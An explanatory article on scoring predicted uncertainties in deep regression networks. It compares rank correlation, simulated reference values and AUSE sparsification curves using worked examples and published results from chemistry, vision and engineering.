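# Scoring uncertainty in deep regression by how well it tracks actual errors

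## Predicted uncertainties, observed errors and the missing ground truth

In regression, a machine learning model predicts a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph or the energy of a molecule. A plain regression neural network outputs only that number, so its user cannot tell how reliable the prediction is. Researchers in uncertainty quantification add a second output that estimates how far off the prediction may be. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) writes the prediction as F(x) and the uncertainty as U(x), where x is the input. In practice the uncertainty is usually a single number, which users read as a standard deviation and write as σ. Most deep learning methods for regression provide only these two numbers and not a full probability distribution, as *n-MeRCI* (Moukari, Simon and colleagues, 2019)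 points out.

Evaluators check whether σ can be trusted, as far as they can, on test data that the network did not see in training. For each test point, they compare σ with the absolute error |y − F(x)|, the distance between the observed value y and the prediction F(x). This check is limited because σ describes a range of possible errors, and each test point provides only one observed error.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

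The most direct recipe gives the network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and trains both together. Training data contain no labels for uncertainty, but Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, explain that none are necessary. The variance learns from the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Up to a constant, the loss for one training example is

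½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes a large variance everywhere, and the second penalizes a small variance wherever the squared error is large. For a squared error of 9, the sum is lowest at σ² = 9. For a group of inputs that the network cannot tell apart, it is lowest at their average squared error. As a side effect, examples with a high predicted variance count for less in training, which reduces the influence of bad labels.

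A deep ensemble adds a second source of information, the disagreement between networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks of the same design, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. Each network learns from the full training set but starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means. Its variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the means. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with variance 1 + 2.67 = 3.67, so σ is about 1.9. Plots of a toy problem, with twenty points from the curve y = x³ plus noise, showed that disagreement alone was a poorer guide than a learned variance. The ensemble helped most away from the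 training points.

Dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal signals to zero at each step, can produce a similar scatter from a single network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted it as approximate Bayesian inference, in which many settings of the weights remain plausible after training. If dropout stays on at test time, running the same input many times gives slightly different predictions. Their average serves as the final prediction and their standard deviation as σ. Kendall and Gal add the variance of these predictions to a predicted noise variance, as in the ensemble.

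Another option is to train a second network to predict the main network's errors. In *SLURP*, Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021) do this for images by freezing the main network and training a side network that takes both the image and the prediction and estimates the size of the error at each pixel. The side network can learn only the average error for similar inputs, since the noise in a single observation is unpredictable by definition.

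These numbers are on different scales. Yu and colleagues map the errors into the range from 0 to 1 before training on them, so an output of 0.7 does not mean 0.7 metres. Even a side network that learned raw absolute errors perfectly would output about 0.8 standard deviations if the errors followed a bell curve, because that is their average absolute size. A score that depends only on the order of the uncertainties is therefore appealing.

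### Noise in the data, ignorance in the model

Kendall and Gal distinguish two reasons why a prediction may be inaccurate. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, which more data of the same kind will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, which differ slightly and are as noisy on the hundredth reading as on the first. Epistemic uncertainty appears where training examples are scarce or absent.

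Noise is homoscedastic if its spread is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if its spread varies with the input. Kendall and Gal illustrate heteroscedastic noise with depth estimation, where a photograph of a richly textured scene should allow a confident estimate but a photograph of a blank wall should not.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues built small artificial data sets that isolate these cases. In the first, the observations follow a cosine curve with noise of standard deviation 0.1 everywhere. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.4 times the absolute value of the curve, so the noise vanishes wherever the curve crosses zero. The third has no training data between x = 0.35 and x = 0.65 but includes test points there. In the first, homoscedastic case, a network that has learned the curve well should output nearly the same σ for every input, so there are no meaningful differences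 in σ by which to rank the inputs.

The boundary between noise and ignorance is partly a matter of choice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the available inputs. For example, if a model predicts house prices without floor area as an input, the price variation due to floor area is noise for that model, but it stops being noise once floor area is added.

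Both kinds end up in the same observed error. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from observations of the form y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε the noise. The error of a fitted network F is then

y − F(x) = ε + (f(x) − F(x))

An observed error combines noise with the model's own mistake. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) writes the expected squared error at x as the noise variance plus the squared model error. If the noise has standard deviation 3 and the model is off by 4, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A perfect model under noise of standard deviation 5 has the same expected squared error. A score computed from the total errors can therefore look good when the estimate of one part is too large and the estimate of the other is too small. For this reason, Sluijterman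 and colleagues object to judging estimates of model ignorance on an ordinary test set.

Methods that rely on disagreement also cannot detect a mistake that every network in an ensemble makes, because the networks agree on it. Lahlou and colleagues show the effect with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model that supplies its own standard deviation. They fitted it to points on either side of a gap, and its uncertainty band failed badly to enclose the true curve in between. Their method therefore trains a second model on the errors and subtracts an estimate of the noise, so that it also counts mistakes common to all plausible models as ignorance.

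### One error per input

Predicted uncertainties are hard to check because a test set lists observed values without the correct σ for each. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted in 2016 that such ground truth is usually unavailable. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) still begin by observing that nobody can see the "true uncertainty", so evaluators must rely on surrogates.

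For noise, the obstacle is mostly practical. Repeated measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions give an estimate of the spread, but few data sets contain them. For labels that come from people, *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the true uncertainty could be defined as the disagreement among human subjects, but raises the question of how many subjects to use and which ones. Simulations avoid the problem because their designer knows both the true function and the noise.

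Valdenegro-Toro argues that uncertainty due to ignorance has no ground truth, even in principle, because it is a property of the model and changes with the model. One can still check whether it behaves sensibly. In his comparison on a noisy sine curve, the uncertainty of ensembles clearly fell as the training set grew, while that of dropout seemed to stay the same. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four methods on one toy problem and finds similar uncertainty bands inside the training region but visibly different ones outside it. Inspecting the bands does not show which of them is right.

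That leaves the errors. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, states the link between an error E and its uncertainty as a model:

E ~ D(0, σ)

The error is a random draw from a distribution D of unspecified shape, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The mean of 0 requires that predictions are not systematically too high or too low, and σ is the spread of the errors that could have occurred.

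Under this model, a large error should come with a large σ, but a small error can occur with any σ, and this affects every score based on ranks. If D is a normal distribution and σ = 10, an absolute error of 1 or less occurs in about 8% of draws. If σ = 1, an error of 10 would practically never occur. Pernot concludes that this asymmetry considerably reduces the interest of tests that rank errors against uncertainties. That seems right as a warning against expecting a perfect match, since the two rankings would not fully match even with the correct σ for every point. The ranking is still informative where the spread really varies between inputs, because larger σ should then bring larger errors on average.

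A single error cannot confirm a single σ, so evaluators have to group test points. For example, they may collect all points with σ near 5 and check whether their errors have a spread of about 5. Pernot calls calibration at individual points "generally unreachable". Narrower groups come closer to it but contain fewer errors from which to estimate the spread.

### Order, size and sharpness

"Good uncertainty" can mean at least three things, and a method can have one without the others.

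It can mean that the points are in the right order, with larger uncertainties where the errors tend to be larger. A ranking score depends only on this order, so multiplying every σ by ten leaves the score unchanged, even though the uncertainties become far too large.

It can also mean calibration, which is agreement in size between the predicted uncertainties and the spread of the observed errors. A method that assigns the same σ to every input can pass a calibration test over the whole data set if σ equals the overall spread of the errors, but it doesn't indicate which predictions to doubt.

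Finally, people prefer predicted uncertainties to be narrow, a property called sharpness. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, not on the observed data. It is of little use on its own, since a method can be sharp by predicting tiny errors everywhere. The usual rule, which Pernot traces to the literature on probabilistic forecasting, is to prefer the sharpest of the calibrated methods.

Which property matters most depends on the use. Pernot contrasts active learning, where a program picks out unreliable predictions so that someone can collect better data there, with predicting a property of one particular molecule. Active learning can work with uncertainties of the wrong size if they still identify the unreliable predictions, but a chemist who wants a range of plausible values for that molecule needs uncertainties of the right size.

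### Five test points and two methods

A data set small enough to check by hand shows how a method can have one of these properties without another. One network makes five predictions, and two methods, A and B, each assign an uncertainty to every prediction. The errors are therefore the same for both methods.

| Test point | Absolute error | σ from method A | σ from method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
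| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Both methods use the numbers 1 to 5 once each, so they are equally sharp. They can differ only in which point gets which number.

Method A does very well on the first four points, where its uncertainties rise with the errors and each exceeds its error by 1. It fails on the fifth point because it gives the worst prediction the smallest uncertainty. Method B gives that prediction its largest uncertainty, as it should, but its uncertainties for the other four points fall as the errors rise.

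Common scores rank the two methods differently, and it is not obvious that they should rank them the same way. A robot that must avoid one disastrous misjudgement of distance is safer with B. Someone sorting routine predictions by reliability would prefer A, especially if the error of 10 is a faulty measurement in the test data rather than a network failure.

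## Rank correlation between uncertainty and error

A direct way to check whether larger uncertainties come with larger errors is to correlate the two across the test set. Evaluators mostly use Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. It is 1 if ranking the test points by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by absolute error, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

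### Spearman, Kendall and Pearson

The calculation starts by replacing each number with its rank. The smallest of n absolute errors gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank n, and the uncertainties get ranks in the same way. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If no two values are equal, this simplifies to

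ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a test point's two ranks. For the five test points and the two methods introduced earlier, the ranks are:

| Test point | Rank of error | Rank of σ, method A | d², method A | Rank of σ, method B | d², method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
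| 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 20 | | 20 |

Both sums are 20, and n(n² − 1) is 120, so both methods score exactly 0. That score suggests the uncertainties are unrelated to the errors, but method A puts four of the five points in the correct order, and method B gives the worst prediction the highest uncertainty.

Kendall's and Pearson's coefficients break the tie in opposite directions. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of test points in which the point with the larger σ also has the larger error, minus the share in which it has the smaller error. Method A orders six of the ten pairs correctly and scores 0.2, while method B orders four correctly and scores −0.2. Pearson's coefficient, the ordinary correlation of the raw numbers, is −0.45 for A and 0.45 for B, because the error of 10 lies far from the others and dominates the covariance.

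If the fifth error were 100 instead of 10, Pearson's coefficients would move to −0.69 and 0.69, but Spearman's and Kendall's would not change, because ranks show which error is largest but not by how much. This helps when the outlier is a faulty measurement, but it is a serious drawback when the outlier is a real failure. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, recommends Spearman's coefficient over Pearson's because it is less sensitive to outliers and also handles nonlinear relationships.

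Ranks also don't depend on the scale of σ. In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) warn that a method can achieve a high Spearman coefficient while constantly assigning low uncertainties to predictions with high errors, so they pair the coefficient with other scores.

### Why correct uncertainties do not score 1

Since each error is a single random draw, even correct uncertainties fall short of 1, and the size of the shortfall can be calculated. Suppose that the errors follow bell curves and that two test points have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₂ the larger. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows a Cauchy distribution, for which probabilities are arctangents, so the point with the larger σ has the larger error with probability

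(2/π) arctan(σ₂/σ₁)

If two predictions have equal standard deviations, each has a 50% chance of having the larger error. If one σ is twice the other, the prediction with the larger σ has the larger error about 70% of the time, and if one is three times the other, about 80%. Even with a tenfold difference, the prediction with the larger σ has the smaller error in 6% of pairs.

Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, demonstrated the effect with simulated errors. They drew one error at each of ten increasing values of σ, which gave a Spearman coefficient of 0.56. When they averaged 100 absolute errors at each σ, the coefficient rose to 1.0. The uncertainties were equally correct in both cases, so the lower coefficient came entirely from having one error per point. A finer grid of σ values gave 0.55, which fell to 0.31 when they kept only σ between 0.5 and 1.5,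 a threefold range that they consider realistic for chemical data.

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, puts the coefficient for valid errors and uncertainties at "around 0.5" and advises against expecting much more. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the real ceiling depends on how much σ varies over the test set. Logarithms make the dependence visible. An absolute error is σ times the absolute value of a standard draw z, so

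log |error| = log σ + log |z|

If each error is σ times an independent standard normal variable z, the correlation between log σ and log |error| is √(v / (v + 1.23)), where v is the variance of log σ and 1.23 is approximately π²/8, the variance of log |z|. Spearman's coefficient behaves similarly. With σ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, v is only about 0.09 and the correlation is 0.27. To reach 0.9, v would have to be above 5, with uncertainties typically a factor of ten above or below their middle value, and few test sets vary that much.

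The ceiling also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If every error were exactly +σ or −σ, with only the sign random, the coefficient would be 1. Pernot considers such a distribution very unlikely in practice, but a network that predicts the midpoint between two equally likely outcomes would have errors close to it.

Researchers have interpreted similar coefficients in opposite ways because there is no fixed ceiling to compare them with. In chemistry examples collected by Rasmussen and colleagues, Tynes and colleagues found values between 0.2 and 0.65 and concluded that their uncertainties were a useful proxy for error on every task. Greenman and colleagues found 0.52 and took this as a warning against relying on the order of the uncertainties.

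### Simulated reference values

Rasmussen and colleagues proposed computing the coefficient that a given set of uncertainties should produce. They replace each test point's observed error with an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution with that point's predicted σ, then compute Spearman's coefficient between the uncertainties and the artificial errors. They repeat this about 1,000 times. The average coefficient is the reference value, and the standard deviation indicates how much the coefficient might vary by chance alone.

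One test used models that predict logP, a measure of how a substance divides between oil and water. Nine random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, used the disagreement between trees as σ. On 5,000 test molecules, their rank correlations between σ and error were only 0.10 to 0.14. The reference values for ideal uncertainties with the same spread were also low, at 0.18 to 0.21, but the observed values fell short of them by several times the simulated standard deviation of 0.01. This happened because the predicted uncertainties varied more than the errors justified, with the low ones too low and, in most of the models, the high ones too high.

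These uncertainties could still help someone choose which predictions to recheck, even when the coefficient was low. For the forest trained on 150,000 molecules, the coefficient was 0.14, but the group of test molecules with the highest uncertainties had nearly twice the typical error of the group with the lowest.

A coefficient can also exceed its reference. One test used a graph neural network, which processes a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The uncertainty for each molecule grew with its distance from the nearest training examples, measured in the network's internal features. The observed coefficient was 0.23, but the reference was only 0.13 because the formula that converted distances into uncertainties produced too narrow a range of uncertainties. A more flexible formula raised the reference to 0.24 but left the observed coefficient at 0.23, since it ranked the molecules in the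 same order.

Comparing the observed coefficient with a reference is therefore mostly a test of calibration. The observed coefficient depends only on the order of the uncertainties, but the reference depends on their relative sizes, and a mismatch in either direction suggests that the relative sizes are wrong. Multiplying every σ by the same number changes neither value, so the comparison cannot detect an overall error of scale.

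Comparing coefficients with their reference values can also reverse a ranking of methods. For the energy needed to remove an electron from metal compounds, Rasmussen and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.41 for an evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. Uncertainties based on distances in an ordinary network scored 0.22. The evidential network's reference was 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its coefficient was three standard deviations below the reference. The distance-based reference was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is compatible with the observed 0.22. The evidential network sorted predictions better, but its largest uncertainties were far too large.

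Pernot objects that the simulation requires assuming a shape for the error distribution, and that the usual choice, a normal distribution, is often wrong. He examined nine published sets of errors and uncertainties for molecules and materials. In at least seven, the errors divided by their σ were clearly not normally distributed. The reference for Spearman's coefficient differed strongly between data sets. It also shifted when he replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values.

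He recommends computing the reference under at least two distributions and discarding it if the results differ by more than their statistical error. Spearman's coefficient failed this test. In his view, if the error distribution is unknown, one can only check that the coefficient is positive, and it makes little sense to compare coefficients between data sets, where the largest value is "not necessarily the better".

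This may be somewhat too strict. For each of the nine data sets, both distributions gave the same answer on whether the observed coefficient matched its reference. Pernot attributes the agreement to chance, and nine data sets are too few to rule that out. Still, comparing a coefficient of 0.2 with an approximate reference is more informative than comparing it with 1, which it cannot reach, as long as no conclusion depends on a difference of a few hundredths. For one set of predictions on a single test set, the coefficient also remains a fair way to compare how well two methods sort those predictions overall.

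### Results on molecules, materials and cars

The largest early comparison in chemistry showed how much the rank correlation depends on the data. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles, dropout, networks that output a variance, distances to the training data, and hybrids that attach a Gaussian process or a random forest to a trained network. They used five data sets of small organic molecules and randomly split each into training, validation and test data eight times.

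No method did well on every data set. A network that predicted its own variance reached a rank correlation of about 0.65 on a synthetic data set, where a simple formula computes the property from the structure without measurement noise. The same method reached about 0.1 on measured lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fats. Other methods also did poorly on lipophilicity, and some coefficients were negative.

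The low coefficient on lipophilicity reflected a real failure of the uncertainties, although the data may also have limited how high it could go. The measurements are noisy, with errors of around half a unit on a logarithmic scale, and they cover a narrow range, so Hirschfeld and colleagues did not necessarily expect any method to succeed. But the failure also shows up in a check that does not involve correlation. On the synthetic data, the quarter of predictions with the lowest uncertainties had a root-mean-square error 75% below that of the whole test set. On lipophilicity, the most certain quarter had a larger error than the whole test set, which should not happen with correct uncertainties, even in noisy data.

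They also warn that a benchmark on a single data set could lead to completely wrong conclusions about which method is best. The study by Tan and colleagues gives an example from interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. When the test data came from the same simulations as the training data, networks that output a variance ranked errors well. For ammonia, the training data included only low-energy shapes, up to 5 kilocalories per mole, while the test data went up to 100. On this test, the variance networks did worst on every score, while ensembles and a method that measured how unusual each input was compared with the training data did well.

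Standard calibration multiplies every σ by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) instead trains a small network to choose a multiplier for each atom based on its surroundings, so the ranking can change. The paper reports order-of-magnitude improvements in the correlation between uncertainties and errors. If this refers to a correlation coefficient, the starting value must have been 0.1 or lower, since no coefficient can exceed 1.

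In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a comparison published by NVIDIA in August 2026, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which normally requires a slow simulation. They computed Spearman's coefficient across each car's surface points and averaged the results over 100 cars of each of three body styles.

| Source of σ | Spearman's coefficient |
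|---|---|
| Gaussian process with learned residual variance | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Gaussian process alone | 0.61 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.55 to 0.56 |

Adding a learned estimate of the remaining error to the Gaussian process gave the highest rank correlations. The simulations contain no measurement noise, so this estimate represents errors that the network makes consistently and can partly predict.

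Dropout's uncertainties ranked the errors well but were too small. On the body style used for training, the errors were about four times as large as the uncertainties implied, and intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained 51%. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the uncertainties for each predicted quantity by a single factor, between 3.6 and 5.0. The intervals then contained 95% of the true values, and the rank correlations stayed the same because multiplying every value by the same factor doesn't change their order.

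They also found that a coefficient can be low because σ is a noisy estimate. In one simulation of air flow around a wing section, they estimated σ from 5, 10, 20 and 40 dropout passes and compared each version with the same errors. The coefficient rose from 0.57 to 0.62, 0.65 and 0.66. They estimate that a standard deviation calculated from five ensemble members has a random error of about 35%, compared with 16% for 20 dropout passes. The ensemble's slightly lower coefficients on cars may therefore be partly due to its small size.

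### The advice to abandon Spearman's coefficient

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues call Spearman's coefficient generally unsuitable for judging uncertainties, mainly because it went to zero in their experiments as the test set grew. They suggest replacing it with AUSE, a score that tracks how the average error falls as the most uncertain points are removed.

The study uses the three artificial data sets described earlier and a fourth, multimodal one, in which the output follows one of two curves at random:

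| Data set | Curve | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Homoscedastic | cos(1.5πx) | 0.1 |
| Heteroscedastic | cos(1.5πx) | 0.4 · \|cos(1.5πx)\| |
| Multimodal | 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), equally likely | 0.05 |
| Epistemic | 0.5 + cos(4πx), with a gap in the training data | 0.05 |

Each data set has 100,000 training points and 1,000 test points. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues trained two models on each data set, a deep ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model. The energy-based model is a network that takes x and a candidate value of y and returns a number that is high if the two fit together. It predicts the y with the highest number and takes its uncertainty from that number. For comparison, they also computed every score for the true distribution that generated the data.

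All the Spearman coefficients on these data sets lie between −0.05 and 0.05. On the heteroscedastic data, the ensemble scored 0.0005, the energy-based model −0.042 and the true distribution 0.028. The ensemble was also tested on samples of 8 to 65,536 points from the heteroscedastic data. Its coefficient had large positive or negative values for small samples and approached zero for large ones. Averages over 100 separate data sets of each size showed a similar drift.

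For the homoscedastic data, the coefficient should be zero, since the correct σ gives no basis for ranking the inputs. If σ is the same for every point, the coefficient is undefined, because the ranks do not vary and the formula divides by zero.

The heteroscedastic result is much harder to accept. The noise in that data set shrinks to nothing near x = 1/3 and reaches its full strength near x = 0, so points with a small σ must have small errors. The data set is simple enough that we can calculate the coefficient the true distribution should have. The calculation below uses only the recipe for the data from Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, and is not their own.

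As x runs evenly from −1 to 1, the angle 1.5πx passes through three complete arches of |cos|, so σ is distributed like 0.4 times the absolute cosine of a random angle. The logarithm of that quantity has variance π²/12, about 0.82. The logarithm of the absolute error has this variance plus the π²/8 that comes from the random draw, which makes about 2.06 in total. The correlation between the two logarithms is therefore

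√( (π²/12) / (π²/12 + π²/8) ) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63

Spearman's coefficient follows from averaging the arctangent formula above over the distribution of σ. Numerical integration gives about 0.54. In a test set of 1,000 points, chance would typically shift the coefficient by 0.02 or 0.03, too little to explain a reported value of 0.028.

The coefficient also should not shrink as the test set grows. As more points are drawn from the same source, it converges to its true value, here 0.54. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues attribute the decline to inputs near x = 0, which have almost the same σ but very different errors, and say that this matters less when points are sparse. These inputs are indeed one reason the coefficient is 0.54 and not 1. But their proportion is the same in a small sample as in a large one, so they cannot drive the coefficient to zero.

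rMD17, a well-known collection of molecular simulations, has been cited as a case where the rank correlation coefficient has worked. Tan and colleagues' test sets from rMD17 contain 1,000 structures per molecule, the same number as the artificial test sets. The coefficient also remained clearly above zero for most methods on the 5,000 molecules used by Rasmussen and colleagues.

Other results in the same study point to a mistake in the calculation. AUSE for the true distribution improves from 0.59 on the homoscedastic data to 0.23 on the heteroscedastic data, as expected if σ had become informative, but Spearman's coefficient stays near zero. On the multimodal data, the ensemble has an almost perfect AUSE of 0.007 but a Spearman coefficient of −0.04, even though both scores use the same ordering of the test points.

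The code may have used positions in place of ranks, which would produce this pattern. Many programming libraries have a sorting function that returns the positions of the sorted items in the original list, and these are easy to confuse with ranks. For the uncertainties 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the ranks are 3, 1 and 2, but the positions are 2, 3 and 1, because the smallest value is second in the list, the next is third and the largest is first. If the data are in random order, two lists of positions are related only where the same test point occupies the same place in both sorted orders. A few such coincidences can produce a sizeable correlation in a sample of eight points, but in a sample of thousands they make up a tiny fraction and the correlation vanishes. This is a conjecture. The paper defines ranks correctly, so any such mistake would be in the code.

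Whatever their cause, these near-zero values don't justify avoiding Spearman's coefficient on large test sets. A better argument for AUSE is that it averages the errors themselves rather than their ranks, so the size of a misranked error affects the score.

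## Sparsification curves, AUSE and the choice of reference

If predicted uncertainties track actual errors, removing the predictions with the largest σ should lower the average error of the rest. A sparsification curve plots this average as an evaluator removes the most uncertain points one by one, starting from the whole test set. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error, is the curve's average height above the lowest possible curve, which comes from removing the points with the largest errors first.

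### Origins in optical flow and stereo vision

Sparsification curves come from computer vision, where one image can require several hundred thousand predictions and a user can often do without the worst of them. In optical flow, a program estimates how far each pixel moves between two frames of a video. In stereo vision, it estimates how far each point shifts between the images of two cameras and uses the shift to calculate the point's distance. Both estimates tend to fail in particular places, such as where an object hides the background in one of the two images.

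Researchers tried to flag pixels with unreliable flow estimates well before neural networks became the dominant method. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, list several attempts, including a 2013 classifier by Mac Aodha and colleagues that estimated whether a pixel's error would exceed a threshold. Sparsification plots were already a common test of these measures. Ilg and colleagues plotted the curve for one of their networks on frames from Sintel, a computer-animated film. Removing the 20% of pixels with the highest uncertainty halved the average error.

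Sparsification curves are hard to compare between networks because a lower curve may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainties. Ilg and colleagues therefore drew a second curve for each network, called the oracle, by removing pixels in order of true error, largest first. This order gives the lowest possible curve for that network. They named the difference between the two curves the sparsification error, and the area under it AUSE.

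On Sintel, an ensemble made with dropout and no learned variance had an AUSE of 0.212. A single network that predicted its own variance reached 0.133, and the best design, which produced eight candidate motions and merged them with a second network, reached 0.095. The more accurate method did not always have the better AUSE. ProbFlow, an older method without a neural network, had a lower average error than one version of the merged design (1.87 pixels against 2.58) but a worse AUSE (0.162 against 0.117).

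### The calculation

Ilg and colleagues described AUSE in words. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues later supplied a formula:

AUSE = (1/MAE) ∫₀¹ [M_σ(α) − M_oracle(α)] dα

Here α is the share of test points removed. M_σ(α) is the mean absolute error of the points left after removing those with the largest σ, and M_oracle(α) is the same average after removing those with the largest absolute errors. MAE is the mean absolute error over the whole test set. With N test points, the integral becomes an average over N steps, from no points removed to one point left. *Structured SIR* (2026), a study of medical image alignment, uses this form but does not divide by MAE.

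The five test points from the opening section have absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so the MAE is 4. In order of decreasing σ, the errors are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10 for Method A, and 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for Method B.

| Points removed | Oracle | Method A | Method B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.33 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
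| 4 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| AUSE | 0 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

For method A, the gaps to the oracle are 0, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9. Their average is 3.37, and dividing by 4 gives 0.84. The random column contains the average over all possible orders, which stays at 4 because a random subset has the same expected error as the whole set.

Spearman's coefficient was 0 for both methods, but AUSE separates them. Method B does better than random, and method A does much worse even though it puts four of the five points in the right order. More than half of A's total comes from the last row, where the only point left is the one with the error of 10.

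This follows from the formula. The point with the smallest σ counts in every step, and in the last step it counts alone. Working through the averages, the area under a sparsification curve is a weighted mean of the absolute errors, in which the point with the k-th smallest σ has the weight

(1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

With five points, the weights run from 0.46 for the most trusted prediction to 0.04 for the least trusted. With 1,000 points, the most trusted prediction counts about 7.5 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and roughly the most trusted 37% count more than they would there. AUSE is therefore mainly a check on confident predictions, and the order among the very uncertain ones matters little.

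*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that AUSE also penalizes a misranked point more heavily if its error is large. If the fifth error in the example were 100 instead of 10, Spearman's coefficient would still be 0 for both methods, but AUSE would rise to 1.86 for A and fall to 0.05 for B.

### Choices that change the number

Two papers can report quite different AUSE values for the same predictions, partly because they use different error measures. Many researchers replace the mean absolute error with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging and so gives large ones more influence. In the example, this changes the scores to 0.82 for A and 0.23 for B. *ImmuVis* (2026), which presents a model for tissue images, reports both versions because the one based on absolute errors depends more on the bulk of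 the errors and less on outliers.

The choice of error measure can change how methods rank by AUSE. Yu and colleagues compared their side network with five other sources of uncertainty for estimating distances in street scenes, training on one image dataset and testing on another, Cityscapes. The side network had the second-best AUSE of the six under RMSE, but the second-worst under absolute error divided by true distance.

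*On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar reversal for dropout in networks that learn to estimate distance from unlabelled video. Under RMSE, dropout's AUSE was 2.57, almost the same as the 2.56 of a network trained to predict its own uncertainty. Under relative error, dropout was no better than a random order. This is probably because dropout's predictions vary more for distant objects, which tend to have the largest errors in metres but not in proportion to their distance.

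Another choice is whether to divide AUSE by the error of the full test set. Without the division, AUSE has the units of the error, so changing metres to millimetres multiplies it by 1,000. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional fields from images, uses a normalized AUSE to compare conditions because the undivided score mixes the size of the errors with the quality of the ranking.

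Dividing by the average error can also reverse a trend. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the images given to a stereo network, and its average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels. AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099 because the errors grew faster than the gap between the curves. Multiplying AUSE by the average error shows that the gap itself grew from 0.16 to 0.54 pixels. Both versions are valid, but a paper that reports an "improved" AUSE under harder conditions needs to state whether it divided by the average error.

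Evaluators of image predictions must also decide whether to rank pixels within each image or across the whole test set. Yu and colleagues computed AUSE separately for each image and averaged the results, because sorting all the test set's pixels together would have needed too much memory. Poggi and colleagues also worked image by image, removing 2% of the pixels at a time.

Ranking pixels only within each image hides a serious failure. Suppose one image has two pixels with errors of 1 and 2 and uncertainties of 10 and 20, while another has errors of 10 and 20 and uncertainties of 1 and 2. The order within each image is perfect, so the average AUSE is 0. Ranking all four pixels together gives an AUSE of 0.86, worse than the 0.54 for a random order, because the network is far more confident about the image with the larger errors. The pooled score is needed when a robot has to decide whether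 to trust its camera at all.

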